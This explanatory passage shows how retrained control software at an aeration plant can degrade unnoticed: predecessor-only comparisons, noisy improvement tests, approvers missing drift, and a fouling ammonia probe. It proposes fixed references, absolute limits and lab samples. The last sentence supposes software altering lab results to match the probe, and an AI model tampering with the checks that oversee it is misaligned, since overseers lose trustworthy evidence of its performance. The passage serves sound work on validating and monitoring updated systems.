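Suppose the aeration plant's software compares each new version only with the one before it, and allows a loss of up to 2% because smaller differences disappear in the noise. Each new version is 1% worse than the last. After twenty updates, the performance left is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82% of the original. With weekly retraining, this takes less than five months, and after a year the figure is 59%. Every version passed.

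Requiring a measured improvement before installing a new version, as on the syringe line, gives only limited protection. If the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a version that is actually 1 point worse will look better about 31% of the time. Software that tested such a version every night would install about twenty of them in 65 nights.

A person who approved each version might not notice either. Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that graded incidents at a drug company's sites. Each grade looked plausible to the staff who approved it. Reviewers discovered the problem only after combining several months of results. One site had never received a high grade, because the model had not been trained on that site's data.

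To fix this, the engineers also store the version they originally approved, run it on the same scenarios as each new version, and reject any new version that performs more than 5% worse. Leaving noise aside, the sixth update fails because it performs at 94.1% of the original's level. The FDA's change plans for medical devices require a comparison with the original for the same reason. Müller and colleagues recommend periodic reviews that cover many versions at once.

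The reference cannot stay the same forever, because a new blower may make it useless. Engineers should then choose and approve a new reference. If the software makes its own latest version the reference, the plant is back to comparing each version with its predecessor. Performance can decline even when engineers replace the reference only once a year, since a 5% loss each year leaves about 60% of the original performance after ten years. The plant therefore also needs requirements that do not refer to any version, such as a maximum number of ammonia breaches a year.

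None of these checks would detect a decline caused by a drifting sensor. Suppose the outlet ammonia probe fouls and reads 1% lower each week. After twenty weeks, it shows 5 milligrams per litre when the true level is 6.1. The software retrains on these readings, and the reference version and the count of breaches rely on them too. A weekly laboratory sample would expose the error, provided that the retraining software cannot adjust the laboratory results to match the probe.
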